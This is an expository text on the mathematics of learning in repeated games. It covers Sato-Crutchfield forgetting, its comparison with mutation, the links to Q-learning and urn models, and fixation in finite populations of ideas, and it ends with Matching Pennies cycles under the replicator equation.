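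In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (2002), the physicists Yuzuru Sato and James Crutchfield describe learners that have no knowledge of a game and respond only to the rewards they receive. Game theory nonetheless describes what these learners do together. Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield add in *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* that such a learner doesn't know whether there are other learners, or how many.

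An uncoupled learner does not know its opponent's payoffs, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it adjusts to defections only as they happen. A player who knew both players' payoffs could predict before the first round that a sensible opponent would defect.

### Many rounds between updates

In the derivation of the replicator equation from exponential weights, each move's score grew at the rate (Ay)ᵢ, as if the player knew her opponent's mixed strategy y. Sato and Crutchfield justify this rate by assuming that the players play many rounds between changes of strategy. Both mixed strategies then stay fixed long enough for each move's average payoff to settle at its expected value. Nicole and colleagues describe the number of rounds as formally infinite and call the assumption a simplification made for convenience.

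Long pauses between updates can also replace knowledge of the game. Suppose a Hawk-Dove player keeps her strategy fixed for 1,000 rounds and plays hawk in 600 of them and dove in 400. Her average payoff from each move is a good estimate of that move's expected payoff, and she needs neither the payoff table nor a view of her opponent's moves. This is one way for a learner who knows nothing about the game to use a rule that updates every score. The estimates are poor for rare moves, since a move with probability 0.001 comes up about once in 1,000 rounds.

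Sato and colleagues consider the assumption appropriate for habits formed slowly, such as movements learned through repeated exercise or the customs of a society, but invalid for rapid adaptation. Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, is more doubtful. He writes that knowledge of the opponent's strategy will be "very hard to achieve" and that short pauses probably fit laboratory experiments better.

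The effect of a short pause between updates depends on sampling error. If the opponent cooperates with probability 0.3, the share of rounds in which he cooperates typically differs from 0.3 by about 0.14 over 10 rounds and by about 0.014 over 1,000. If the player updates every N rounds, each update adds an error proportional to Γ/√N to the logarithms of the player's probabilities. One unit of replicator time takes 1/Γ updates, so by the same square-root argument as for Cross's rule, the total error over that time is proportional to Γ/√N × √(1/Γ) = √(Γ/N).

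One unit of time also contains N/Γ rounds, so the error depends only on this number. A player with Γ = 0.5 who updates every 100 rounds plays 200 rounds per unit of time. So does a player with Γ = 0.005 who updates after every round, and she strays from the smooth path by about the same amount. Players can therefore stay close to the smooth path by taking small steps instead of waiting many rounds between updates, as they do under Cross's rule.

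### Scores that fade

Under plain exponential weights, a payoff from the first round counts as much as one from yesterday. Sato-Crutchfield learning drops this feature. At each update, the player first reduces every score by a fraction α, the forgetting rate, and then adds the new payoff:

new Uᵢ = (1 − α)Uᵢ + (Ay)ᵢ.

With α = 0.1, a payoff loses about half its weight after seven updates. The scores also no longer grow without limit. The score of a move that earns 1 every time levels off at 1/α = 10.

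Fading scores let the player adapt faster. When an opponent played dove for 100 rounds and then switched to hawk, a player with permanent scores needed another 100 rounds to return to even odds. If her scores fade, with an update after every round and α = 0.1, hawk's lead over dove levels off at 10 instead of reaching 100. After the switch, the lead shrinks by a tenth each round and then drops by another point, so it disappears within seven rounds.

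To find the limiting equation, start with scores that change continuously at the rate

dUᵢ/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − αUᵢ.

The player still makes move i with probability xᵢ = e^(ΓUᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(ΓUₖ) over all moves. As before, a share grows when its score rises faster than the average score:

dxᵢ/dt = Γxᵢ [ dUᵢ/dt − Σ xₖ dUₖ/dt ],

where Σ now runs over all moves k. Putting in the rates of change of the scores gives

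dxᵢ/dt = Γxᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ] − αxᵢ · Γ[ Uᵢ − Σ xₖUₖ ].

The scores can be removed from the last bracket. Taking logarithms of the choice rule gives ΓUᵢ = ln xᵢ + ln Z. The term ln Z is the same for every move, so it cancels when we subtract the average, and

Γ[ Uᵢ − Σ xₖUₖ ] = ln xᵢ − Σ xₖ ln xₖ.

With λ = α/Γ, the result is

dxᵢ/dt = Γxᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay − λ( ln xᵢ − Σ xₖ ln xₖ ) ].

This is the Sato-Crutchfield equation for the first player, and the second player's has the same form. If α is zero, the new term vanishes and the replicator equation remains. The forgetting strength λ is measured in the same units as payoffs.

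Nicole and colleagues point out that the equation is an ordinary replicator equation for a modified payoff, (Ay)ᵢ − λ ln xᵢ. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the added term is a bonus, and it is larger for rarer moves. The bonus is 0.69λ for a move with probability 0.5, 2.3λ for probability 0.1, and 4.6λ for probability 0.01. It pulls the shares towards equality and has no effect when they are equal.

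In information theory, −ln xᵢ is the surprise of seeing move i, and the average surprise is the entropy of the mixed strategy, which measures how unpredictable the player is. Sato and colleagues therefore interpret the equation as a balance between payoffs, which concentrate probability on the best move, and memory loss, which makes the player more random.

### Where forgetful players come to rest

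At a rest point where every move has some probability, the bracket in the equation must be zero for every move. This means that (Ay)ᵢ − λ ln xᵢ is the same number for all of them, so

xᵢ = e^((Ay)ᵢ/λ) / [ e^((Ay)₁/λ) + … + e^((Ay)ₙ/λ) ].

The formula also follows from the scores. A fading score levels off when its losses equal its gains, at Uᵢ = (Ay)ᵢ/α. Multiplying by Γ gives (Ay)ᵢ/λ. The rest points therefore depend only on the ratio of α to Γ, but the speed at which play settles depends on both. A player with α = Γ = 0.5 has the same rest points as one with α = Γ = 0.05, although the second remembers about ten times as far back.

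Economists call a pair of mixed strategies that satisfies this formula for both players a quantal response equilibrium. In it, each player favours better moves without always choosing the best one. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) describes each player's equilibrium strategy as the one that maximises expected payoff plus λ times the strategy's entropy. As λ approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. As λ grows without limit, each player's strategy approaches equal probability for every move.

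States in which each player always makes the same move are still rest points, because a share of zero stays at zero. But a tiny, nonzero share now grows because its rarity bonus is large. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) notes that forgetful learners cannot end up in these states.

### Cooperation kept alive by forgetting

In the Prisoner's Dilemma table used earlier, defection earns 1 + x more than cooperation when the opponent cooperates with probability x. If both players have the same forgetting strength, they come to rest at the same probability of cooperating, which satisfies

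x = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + x)/λ)).

No simple formula solves the equation, but trial and error finds the answer quickly. For λ = 1, putting 0.23 into the right-hand side gives 0.226, and putting in 0.2267 gives 0.2267.

| Forgetting strength λ | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.90 |

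Two forgetful players thus earn more than two players with perfect memories. But each would earn more with a longer memory, whatever the other's memory is like, so choosing how much to remember is itself a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if one player has λ = 1 and the other remembers everything and always defects, the forgetful player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 and earns 0.73 per round, while the player with the perfect memory earns 2.08.

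The effect is strong only if the player's memory is short relative to her sensitivity to payoffs. With Γ = 0.5, a player who forgets 1 percent at each update has λ = 0.02, and the formula gives a probability of cooperating below one in 10²¹.

Ahmed, Hegazi and Elgazzar, in *Sato-Crutchfield formulation for some Evolutionary Games*, use a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1. Defection always earns exactly 1 more, so the share of cooperation at the rest point is 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)), or 0.27 for λ = 1. They suggest that memory loss, which they treat as equivalent to making mistakes, can explain why cooperation exists among defectors. This claims too much, because forgetting keeps every inferior move in use to the same degree, whether or not the move helps anyone. In the Harmony game, where cooperation is dominant, the same term keeps defection in use.

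Forgetting can also change who gives way in Hawk-Dove. Without it, two learners move apart until one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. Close to half and half, the advantage that drives them apart and the pull of forgetting back towards equal shares are both proportional to the difference in how often they play hawk. With the payoffs used earlier, the pull is stronger when λ exceeds one half, and both players settle at half hawk. With λ = 0.3 they still separate, but incompletely, with one playing hawk about 95 percent of the time and the other about 5 percent.

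### Forgetting and mutation

In biology, offspring sometimes differ from their parents, and mutation of this kind also keeps inferior types from disappearing. Bauer and colleagues write the replicator equation with mutation as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ] + M(cᵢ − xᵢ),

where M is the mutation rate and the numbers cᵢ, which add up to one, are the shares that mutation alone would produce. Galla finds the effects of memory loss "very similar" to those of mutation. Both move the rest points away from the corners, and both make play nearly random when they are strong.

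They differ when weak. Suppose one of two moves always earns 1 less than the other, as cooperation does with Ahmed and colleagues' payoffs. The table gives the worse move's share at the rest point, with Γ = 1 and c₁ = c₂ = ½.

| Strength (λ or M) | Share under forgetting | Share under mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.8% |

Under forgetting, the share of a bad move shrinks exponentially as λ falls. Under mutation, it shrinks only in proportion to M, because mutation keeps creating the bad move at a steady rate however rare it is. Mutation can also bring back a move whose share has reached exactly zero, but forgetting cannot, because xᵢ multiplies its rarity bonus too. An experiment on people's errors could in principle tell the two apart by making a bad move gradually worse. Under forgetting the move should practically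 vanish, whereas under mutation it should remain noticeable.

A player can have something like mutation without knowing the game. Bauer and colleagues add the term θM(cᵢ − xᵢ), where θ is the step size, to each round of Cross's rule, so that the player's probabilities drift slightly towards a fixed mixture. They prove that as θ shrinks, her strategy follows the replicator equation with mutation over any fixed period. The extra term also keeps her from locking into one move. With payoffs between 0 and 1, two moves, M = 0.1 and c₁ = c₂ = ½, a probability that starts above 0.045 never falls below it. Two players who happen to start cooperating will therefore keep trying defection often enough to find out that it has a higher payoff.

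### What small samples do to forgetful players

Without forgetting, errors in sampling the opponent's moves gradually matter less, because the scores keep growing and any lasting difference in payoffs eventually outweighs the errors. With forgetting, a score effectively depends on the last 1/α updates, so recent errors always make up a noticeable part of it.

*Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) measures the effect of sampling error in simulations where players update their scores every N rounds, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the earlier table. With Γ = 0.5 and forgetting rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, averages over 1,000 simulated pairs who updated every 10 rounds closely matched the path calculated without sampling error. Individual pairs fluctuated around that path, and the spread of their strategies shrank in proportion to 1/√N. For α = 0.5, by a rough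 calculation, the standard deviation of each player's probability of cooperating is about 0.014 with N = 10 and 0.043 with N = 1. Both are small compared with the average probability of 0.23, so sampling error has little effect here.

It matters much more in rock-paper-scissors. Galla gives a win a payoff of 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If one player starts to favour rock, the other shifts towards paper, which makes the first shift towards scissors, and so on. With Γ = 0.1, α = 0.01 and no sampling error, these shifts form a shrinking spiral that ends with both players choosing each move a third of the time. From Galla's formulas, one turn of the spiral takes about 108 updates, and each turn is about 60 percent smaller than the last.

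With only 10 rounds between updates, the spiral never dies out. Sampling errors keep disturbing the players, and disturbances that fit the 108-update rhythm reinforce each other. Galla found sustained, fairly regular cycles. By the same kind of rough calculation, the probability of rock varies around one third with a standard deviation of nearly 0.07. Averaging over many pairs would hide these cycles and give a steady one third, because at any moment different pairs are at different points in the cycle.

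*Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) reports similar cycles in Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors for lagging-anchor learning, which pulls each player's strategy towards a slowly moving average of her past strategies. The rule was meant to make learners converge to equilibrium, but the paper concludes that imperfect sampling can seriously interfere with this.

The same kind of noise occurs in finite animal populations, where chance in who meets whom and who reproduces causes cycles that the smooth equation lacks. Galla stresses that the noise comes from the limited size of the population in animals, but from the limited number of moves his learners observe before adjusting their strategies.

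### The link to Q-learning

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 as a way for a program to learn from rewards. In a repeated game where the learner ignores the history of play, it takes a simple form. The learner keeps an estimate Qᵢ of what each move pays. After making move i and receiving a payoff, she moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new Qᵢ = Qᵢ + α(payoff − Qᵢ).

The other estimates stay the same. One common way for her to choose her next move is the exponential rule, with the estimates as scores.

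Suppose first that she could update every estimate in every round. Each would change at the rate α[(Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ], which is the rate for a fading score with the payoff multiplied by α. The derivation above then gives

dxᵢ/dt = αΓxᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay − (1/Γ)( ln xᵢ − Σ xₖ ln xₖ ) ].

The forgetting strength is now 1/Γ, which computer scientists call the temperature. The rate α no longer affects where she ends up, because her average of past payoffs levels off at the expected payoff however quickly she forgets old ones. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game*, a 2026 paper on learning in large groups, likewise notes that, except in special cases, multiplying the payoff by α amounts to redefining the choice intensity.

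The link between this method and the replicator equation comes from *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003), which derived equations for Q-learning in games. A learning program has to divide its time between exploiting the option it currently rates best and exploring alternatives. Exploitation corresponds to selection, the replicator part of the equation, and exploration corresponds to mutation, which pulls towards equal shares. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) survey research on learning programs that uses equations of this kind.

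An ordinary Q-learner doesn't fit the equation exactly, because she updates only the estimate for the move she just made. She makes move i with probability xᵢ, so its estimate changes on average by αxᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ] per round. The extra factor xᵢ can even reverse the direction of learning for a while. Suppose move 1 always pays 1 and move 2 always pays 0.9, but her current estimates are 0 and 0.22. With Γ = 10, she makes move 1 about 10 percent of the time, so on average her estimate for move 2 rises faster at first, and she shifts further toward the worse move.

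| | Average change in Q₁ per round | Average change in Q₂ per round |
|---|---|---|
| She updates both estimates | α × 1 = 1.00α | α × 0.68 = 0.68α |
| She updates only the move she made | 0.1 × α × 1 = 0.10α | 0.9 × α × 0.68 = 0.61α |

If she updates both estimates, she shifts towards the better move 1. If she updates only the estimate for the move she made, the estimate for move 2 rises six times as fast, and she shifts towards the worse move. This reversal is temporary. Both cases have the same rest points, because each estimate keeps changing on average until it equals the expected payoff of its move, but the equation can be badly wrong about the path to them.

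Sato and colleagues do not address this difference. Their round-by-round rule credits only the move the agent made, but their limit uses each move's full average payoff, without the factor xᵢ. The limit is correct if, between changes of strategy, the agent averages each move's payoffs over only the rounds in which she made it.

A known remedy, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, divides the size of each update by the probability of the move, so that rare moves get larger updates. The method has to cap this adjustment, since dividing by a tiny probability would make the step enormous. Bauer and colleagues observe that the work linking this method to the replicator equation assumes the limit without proving it. They have no proof for their own variant with exponential choice either. They suspect its strategies vary more from step to step than those of their modified Cross's rule, which makes the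 proof harder.

### A learner who never forgets

The economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev used the Roth–Erev rule to model how people learn in laboratory games. It is close to the rule Harley proposed for animals. Ianni (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*, describes the player's mind as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each move. To choose a move, the player draws a ball at random. She then puts it back and adds a number of balls of that colour equal to her payoff. Payoffs must be positive, and the balls are divisible, so a payoff of 0.5 adds half a ball.

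If the urn contains 6 balls for heads and 4 for tails, and heads earns 1, the probability of heads rises from 0.6 to 7/11 = 0.636. If it contains 60 and 40, the same payoff raises the probability only to 61/101 = 0.604. In general, when the urn holds B balls and the player's move pays u, the probability p of that move rises by

[ u/(B + u) ] (1 − p).

This is Cross's rule with a step size of 1/(B + u), which shrinks as the urn fills. When B is large compared with u, the step is close to 1/B whichever move she makes. The expected change in xᵢ is then approximately

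(1/B) xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ].

The player's strategy moves in the direction given by the replicator equation, but more and more slowly. Ianni proves this up to an explicit error term that becomes negligible. Psychologists call the slowdown the power law of practice. People improve quickly at first and then by smaller and smaller amounts.

Learning slows severely as the urn fills. Suppose the urn starts with 10 balls and the player earns 1 per round on average. The first unit of replicator time then takes about 17 rounds, the second about 47 and the tenth about 139,000. Adding 10 to every payoff would not change the replicator equation, but it fills the urn much faster, so 1,000 rounds cover only about 0.64 units of time instead of 4.6. Two players who earn different amounts therefore also learn at different speeds, which Ianni handles by putting both on a common time scale.

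Under the Roth-Erev rule, only the move she made earns balls, so the better move gains them faster partly because she plays it more often. With payoffs of 3 and 1 and 10 balls of each colour at the start, she makes the worse move only about 2 percent of the time after 1,000 rounds, on the average path. If every move earned balls in every round, she would keep making the worse move, as in the earlier example with the same payoffs.

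If the player discards balls after each round to keep the total fixed, taking them from each colour in proportion to its share, she follows Cross's rule with a constant step. A Cross learner forgets in this sense, since old payoffs count for less and less. Sato-Crutchfield forgetting pulls the player towards equal shares because it shrinks the differences between the scores, but discarding balls in proportion leaves the mixture unchanged.

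Keeping every ball also prevents urn learners from getting locked into cooperation, as Cross learners can. In each round of mutual cooperation, a Cross learner's probability of defecting falls by a constant factor. An urn learner's balls for defection stay in the urn while the total grows by a roughly constant amount per round, so after n rounds of mutual cooperation her probability of defecting falls only in proportion to 1/n. The sum of 1/n over all rounds is infinite, so she is certain to keep returning to defection. Ianni proves that in games where each player has a strictly dominant move, each urn learner's probability of playing that move converges to 1.

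## When the population of ideas is finite

The replicator equation assumes an unlimited number of ideas in each mind, so luck in copying averages out. Nicole and colleagues give each mind a fixed number of ideas, N, and change them one at a time. Luck then affects the mix of ideas, and a mind can lose an idea completely.

### One update

Take two Hawk-Dove players with ten ideas each. The first player holds six hawks and four doves, and her opponent holds four hawks and six doves. To update her mind, she draws one idea at random as a candidate for copying, puts it back, and draws another as a candidate for replacement. Both ideas then play against a single idea drawn at random from the opponent's mind. The copy takes the place of the other idea with probability

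½ [ 1 + Γ × (payoff of the idea to copy − payoff of the idea to replace) ].

Suppose she has drawn a hawk to copy and a dove to replace, and Γ = 0.1, the value that Nicole and colleagues use throughout. Against a dove from the opponent's mind, hawk earns 2 and dove earns 1, so the hawk replaces the dove with probability 0.55, which would leave her with seven hawks and three doves. Against a hawk, her hawk earns −1 and her dove earns 0, so the probability is 0.45. If she draws two ideas of the same kind, nothing changes.

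A worse idea therefore replaces a better one almost half the time, whereas Schlag's imitators never copied anyone who had done worse. Ideas in this model keep replacing one another even when all of them earn the same. Biologists call the resulting random change in shares drift.

To compare the two ideas, the player must know what both would have earned, so she needs the same information as under exponential weights. Her opponent's move can serve as the idea from his mind, because he draws his moves at random too. She doesn't need the long pauses between updates that Sato and Crutchfield assumed, because a single opposing idea gives the right result on average, as a single observed payoff did for Schlag's imitators.

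### How the replicator equation returns

In the example, she draws a hawk to copy and a dove to replace with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. She then makes the replacement with probability 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.51, averaged over the opponent's ideas. The number of hawks therefore rises by one with probability 0.24 × 0.51 = 0.1224 and, by the same reasoning, falls by one with probability 0.24 × 0.49 = 0.1176. The average gain per update is 0.0048 hawks, which equals Γx(1 − x) times the difference between the expected payoffs (0.8 for hawk and 0.6 for dove).

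Each idea makes up 1/N of the population. If N updates count as one generation, the share of hawks changes on average by 0.0048 per generation, whatever N is. This average change follows the replicator equation for two moves, with the rate multiplied by Γ.

The effect of luck does depend on N, the number of ideas. In one generation, luck typically moves the share x by about √(x(1 − x)/N). With ten ideas that is 0.15, about thirty times the average change. One unit of replicator time takes 1/Γ = 10 generations, over which the average change is about 0.05. Over the same period, luck typically moves the share by 0.11 with 200 ideas and by 0.011 with 20,000.

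In *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) established this limit for populations of players who compare payoffs in pairs. In their simulated Prisoner's Dilemma, both the variance and the average error of the equation shrank in proportion to 1/N. They also showed that the resulting equation depends on the copying rule. Under the Moran process, an older model from genetics, individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoff and each offspring replaces a random member of the population. This gives a different version of the replicator equation, in which every rate of change is divided by a quantity that grows with the average payoff.

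### A bonus for rare ideas

Nicole and colleagues want the limit to be the Sato-Crutchfield equation, in which old payoffs fade, so they add the bonus −λ ln(share) to the payoff of each idea. With two moves and n ideas for move 1, an idea for move 1 replaces an idea for move 2 with probability

½ [ 1 + Γ( π₁ − π₂ − λ ln(n/(N − n)) ) ],

where π₁ and π₂ are the expected payoffs. For six hawks and four doves with λ = 0.3, the logarithmic term takes 0.12 from hawk's advantage of 0.2, and the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.504. For a single dove among 199 hawks, the bonus in dove's favour is 1.59.

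The formula fails if the bonus is large enough to push a probability below 0 or above 1. In Matching Pennies with Γ = 0.1, Nicole and colleagues' bound guarantees valid probabilities as long as λ is at most 8/ln(N − 1). This limit is about 1.5 for 200 ideas and 0.43 for a hundred million, so the restriction is mild in practice. An S-shaped copying rule would avoid the restriction and have the same rest points, but the players would follow different paths.

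In Sato-Crutchfield learning, the bonus results from fading scores. Here the mind stores only its current ideas, so there are no scores to fade. To get the same bonus, the player would need some sense of how common each idea is in her own mind and would have to favour the rare ones. Nicole and colleagues therefore also describe λ as the strength of a preference for rare ideas, which seems the better description because the model reproduces the average effect of forgetting without including any forgetting.

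### How long until one idea takes over

A mind with a finite number of ideas can reach fixation, where all N ideas are the same and copying can no longer change anything. With two players, fixation means both minds have become uniform. How long this takes depends on the game and on λ. Nicole and colleagues measured this time in generations, mostly by simulation.

**Matching Pennies.** Both minds start with equal numbers of heads and tails. Under the replicator equation, the two players circle the half-and-half point at a constant distance, so nothing stops drift from moving them outwards. The distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of time, and each step is smaller in a larger mind, so without forgetting, the time to fixation grows in proportion to N. Traulsen and colleagues found that the average movement is outwards at every finite N and vanishes only as N goes to infinity.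 Under the Moran process, by contrast, populations above a critical size spiral inwards.

With λ = 0.3, the time to fixation grows roughly exponentially with N. The half-and-half point now attracts the players, and the bonus pulls them back toward it whenever chance moves them away. Fixation requires a long run of chance steps away from that point, and such runs become exponentially rarer as the number of ideas increases.

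The size of the difference is clear in the case of a single mind whose opponent never learns and shows heads half the time, so both moves earn 0 on average. If the mind starts evenly split and Γ = 0.1, the copying probabilities give these average times.

| Number of ideas | Generations to fixation, no forgetting | Generations to fixation, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 140 |
| 100 | 140 | 750 |
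| 200 | 280 | 25,000 |

In the dominance game, the first player's move 2 always earns her 1 more than her move 1. The second player earns 1 if his move number differs from hers and 0 otherwise. Without forgetting, the time to fixation grows with the logarithm of N, because the players are already moving towards a pure state. The share of the first player's inferior idea falls by about a tenth per generation, and the idea dies out around when its share would fall below 1/N. That takes roughly (ln N)/Γ generations, or 46 for 100 ideas and 92 for 10,000.

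With λ = 0.5 the growth is again roughly exponential. The inferior idea now has a share of about 12 percent in the first player's mind at the rest point. In a mind of 100 ideas that is about a dozen copies, and they must all disappear by chance while the bonus keeps replenishing them.

**Coordination games.** In these games each move does best when it is already common. Nicole and colleagues studied them mainly with a single population whose ideas play against each other, which they call a warm-up for the case of two learners. As a model of one mind, a single population would suit a person choosing between two instruments, each of which becomes more rewarding the more she practises it.

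In most of the games studied, stronger forgetting delays fixation. In this game, if the better idea starts out rare, the time to fixation can rise and then fall as λ grows. When λ is small, the better idea soon dies out by chance, and the mind settles on the worse one. At a somewhat larger λ, the bonus nearly cancels the better idea's disadvantage of being rare, so its share hardly changes for a long time. When λ is larger still, the bonus raises the better idea's share past the point where it would grow even without the bonus. The better idea then spreads quickly, and the worse one dies out soon afterwards.

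Nicole and colleagues show this effect with N = 1,000. They expect something similar when two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, though they could not simulate large enough minds to show it. If such players don't forget, the starting point largely determines which agreement they reach when N is large, but chance can change the result when N is small.

### Extinct ideas stay extinct

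Forgetting makes a rare idea less likely to disappear but cannot bring it back once it is gone. Suppose a single dove is left among 200 ideas, both moves earn the same, and λ = 0.3. When the number of doves next changes, it rises with probability 0.58 and falls to zero with probability 0.42. If it falls to zero, there is no dove left to copy.

Mutation could bring the dove back. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* includes it in copying processes of this kind. If every update also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning an idea into the other move, a lost dove would reappear after about a thousand updates on average, so fixation would never be permanent.

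This difference hardly shows in a mind with unlimited ideas, because any mixture, however lopsided, moves away from the pure states in both cases. But when the number of ideas is finite, chance can carry the player to a pure state, and the difference is then permanent.

This permanence comes from the finite number of ideas, not from forgetting as such. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, studied players who keep scores and choose by the exponential rule. The players updated every N rounds, so luck came from sampling errors. In Hawk-Dove without forgetting, one player ended up almost always playing hawk and the other almost always playing dove, after a time that grew with the logarithm of N. But the replicator equation itself leads two learners to this outcome, and luck only decided which one became the hawk. Realpe-Gomez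 and colleagues found no game in which drift alone caused fixation, and with forgetting their players did not fixate at all.

Players who keep scores can return to a neglected move because they still have its score. In Matching Pennies, a player may drift towards always showing heads, but a run of rounds in which tails would have won raises the score of tails again. Exponential choice never gives a move a probability of exactly zero, so fixation for these players has to be defined by a threshold. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues counted a player as fixated once her probability of choosing a move was within 0.00001 of 0 or 1.

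So two models that approach the same equation for large N differ on whether a forgetful player can abandon a move for good. The score-keeping version seems more plausible for a game with a few known moves, since someone who hasn't played dove for a year still knows that she could. Permanent loss is easier to believe for ideas that a person has to think up, such as a complicated plan for a whole series of rounds.

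### What N could stand for

Nicole and colleagues do not say what N corresponds to in a real mind. They mostly use N = 200 for a single population because it is large enough for the replicator equation to be a useful guide and small enough for chance to have a visible effect.

The number of ideas may correspond to how precisely a mind can hold a probability. With N ideas, a player's probability of playing hawk can take only the N + 1 values 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. Tee and Taylor (2020), in *A Quantized Representation of Probability in the Brain*, looked for such steps in people's judgements of gambles. Participants chose between one roulette wheel and a set of two or three wheels that all had to stop on gold. The experimenters adjusted the single wheel until a participant chose both options equally often, then inferred how she perceived the probabilities. A model with 16 levels of probability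 fitted the choices of 59 of the 76 participants better than one with a continuous scale.

If a player's mind held that many ideas, learning would be unreliable at Γ = 0.1. Suppose one move always earns 1 more than the other, and the player starts with eight ideas of each. The probability that the worse move takes over is 1/(1 + (11/9)⁸), or about one in six. Raising Γ to 0.5 lowers it to about one in 6,600, so reliability depends on the strength of selection as well as the number of ideas. If the two moves were equally good, the player would permanently lose one of them after about 340 updates on average.

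The evidence for 16 levels does not support these conclusions. Tee and Taylor's participants judged the probabilities of wheels in front of them, which may not be stored in the same way as their own inclinations to act. Also, a player who rounds her probability of playing hawk to the nearest sixteenth may not respond to small differences in payoff, but the rounding does not make that probability drift when both moves earn the same.

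Psychologists had used a finite population to model a single learner more than fifty years earlier. Atkinson and Estes (1962), in *Stimulus Sampling Theory*, represent a situation as a set of elements, each linked to one response. In the simplest version, the learner samples one element per trial and makes the response linked to it, so the probability of a response is the fraction of elements linked to it, as with ideas. They also treat the linear learning model, of the kind Bush and Mosteller used, as a limiting case, much as the replicator equation is the limit for large N. They warn against identifying the elements with simple physiological units such as receptor cells, and the same caution should apply to ideas.

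After a trial, an element can become linked to whichever response was reinforced, even if no other element is linked to that response, whereas an idea in Nicole and colleagues' model can only be replaced by a copy of another idea in the same mind. A learner with a single element can therefore still switch responses, but a mind with a single idea can never change. Copying is the part of the model taken most directly from biology, and the learning task does not require it.

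Observing how often people make each move would not reveal N. In *Applications of a Markov Model to Two-Person Noncooperative Games*, Atkinson and Suppes had 88 students play in pairs for 210 trials, and predicted their behaviour by assuming that each student had just one element. For one group, the model predicted that the two players would choose their first response 55 and 28 percent of the time in the last 90 trials, and the actual figures were 55 and 25 percent. But a linear model, in which the probability moves along a continuous scale, predicts the same averages, so their accuracy was not evidence that each student had a single element. The two models differ in how much individual players vary and in how often a player repeats a response. Some changes from one trial to the next that the one-element model ruled out did occur.

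## Where this kind of learning leads: equilibrium, cycles and chaos

Several learning rules approach the replicator equation as their steps get smaller. Two learners who follow this equation settle to an equilibrium in some games and cycle forever in others. In a slightly altered version of rock-paper-scissors, their play can be too chaotic to predict for long. The results below are for the standard two-population equation unless the text mentions forgetting, larger steps or a single population.

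### What the equation guarantees

A strictly dominated move dies out, because the better move's lead in score never stops growing. The same happens to a move that only a mixture dominates. Suppose move 1 earns 3 if the opponent goes left and 0 if he goes right, move 2 earns 0 and 3, and move 3 earns 1 either way. Moves 1 and 2 are each sometimes worse than move 3, but a player who tosses a coin between them expects 1.5 whatever the opponent does. Under the replicator equation the quantity

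½ ln x₁ + ½ ln x₂ − ln x₃

grows at the rate 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, since the average payoff cancels. The first two terms can never be positive, so the growth has to come from the last one, and x₃ shrinks towards zero at least as fast as e^(−t/2). Once one player's dominated moves have nearly vanished, some of the opponent's moves may have lost the only thing they were good against, and they die out too.

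Strict Nash equilibria attract nearby play. Castro (2016), in *Learning by replicator and best-response*, uses the fact that wherever a move is the best reply, its share grows relative to every other share. This drives two Hawk-Dove learners towards opposite moves once one plays hawk more than half the time and the other less, because each player's shift towards the best reply increases the advantage of the other's best reply. The same argument works near any strict equilibrium, though perhaps only in a small region around it.

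If a path starts with every move in use and converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose it converged to some other pair of strategies. At least one player would then have a move that earns more than that player's average against the opponent's limiting strategy, say by c. From some time on, that move's share would grow at a rate of at least c/2, so it would eventually exceed one, which is impossible. *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Viossat, 2012) cites this result as part of the "folk theorem" of evolutionary game theory. The result requires every move to be in use at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who never defect stay at mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium.

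None of this implies that a path converges. Paths do converge in potential games, where each outcome can be given a number that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player switches moves. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a potential game, with 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a lone defection and 3 for mutual defection. Switching to defection gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and the number rises by the same amounts. Under the replicator equation, the expected value of this number rises at a rate equal to the variance of the first player's expected payoffs plus the variance of the second's, with each move weighted by its probability. The expected value keeps rising as long as the players' probabilities are changing, so they cannot cycle. Their actual payoffs may still fall, as they do when both players move from cooperation to defection.

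### Circling in Matching Pennies

With x and y as the two players' probabilities of heads, the equations for Matching Pennies were

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Let K = x(1 − x)y(1 − y). The logarithm of K changes at the rate

(1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) · dx/dt + (1 − 2y)/(y(1 − y)) · dy/dt.

Putting in the two equations cancels the denominators and leaves

2(1 − 2x)(2y − 1) − 2(1 − 2y)(2x − 1).

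The two products are equal because each is the other with the signs of both factors reversed. The rate is therefore zero, and K is constant along every path.

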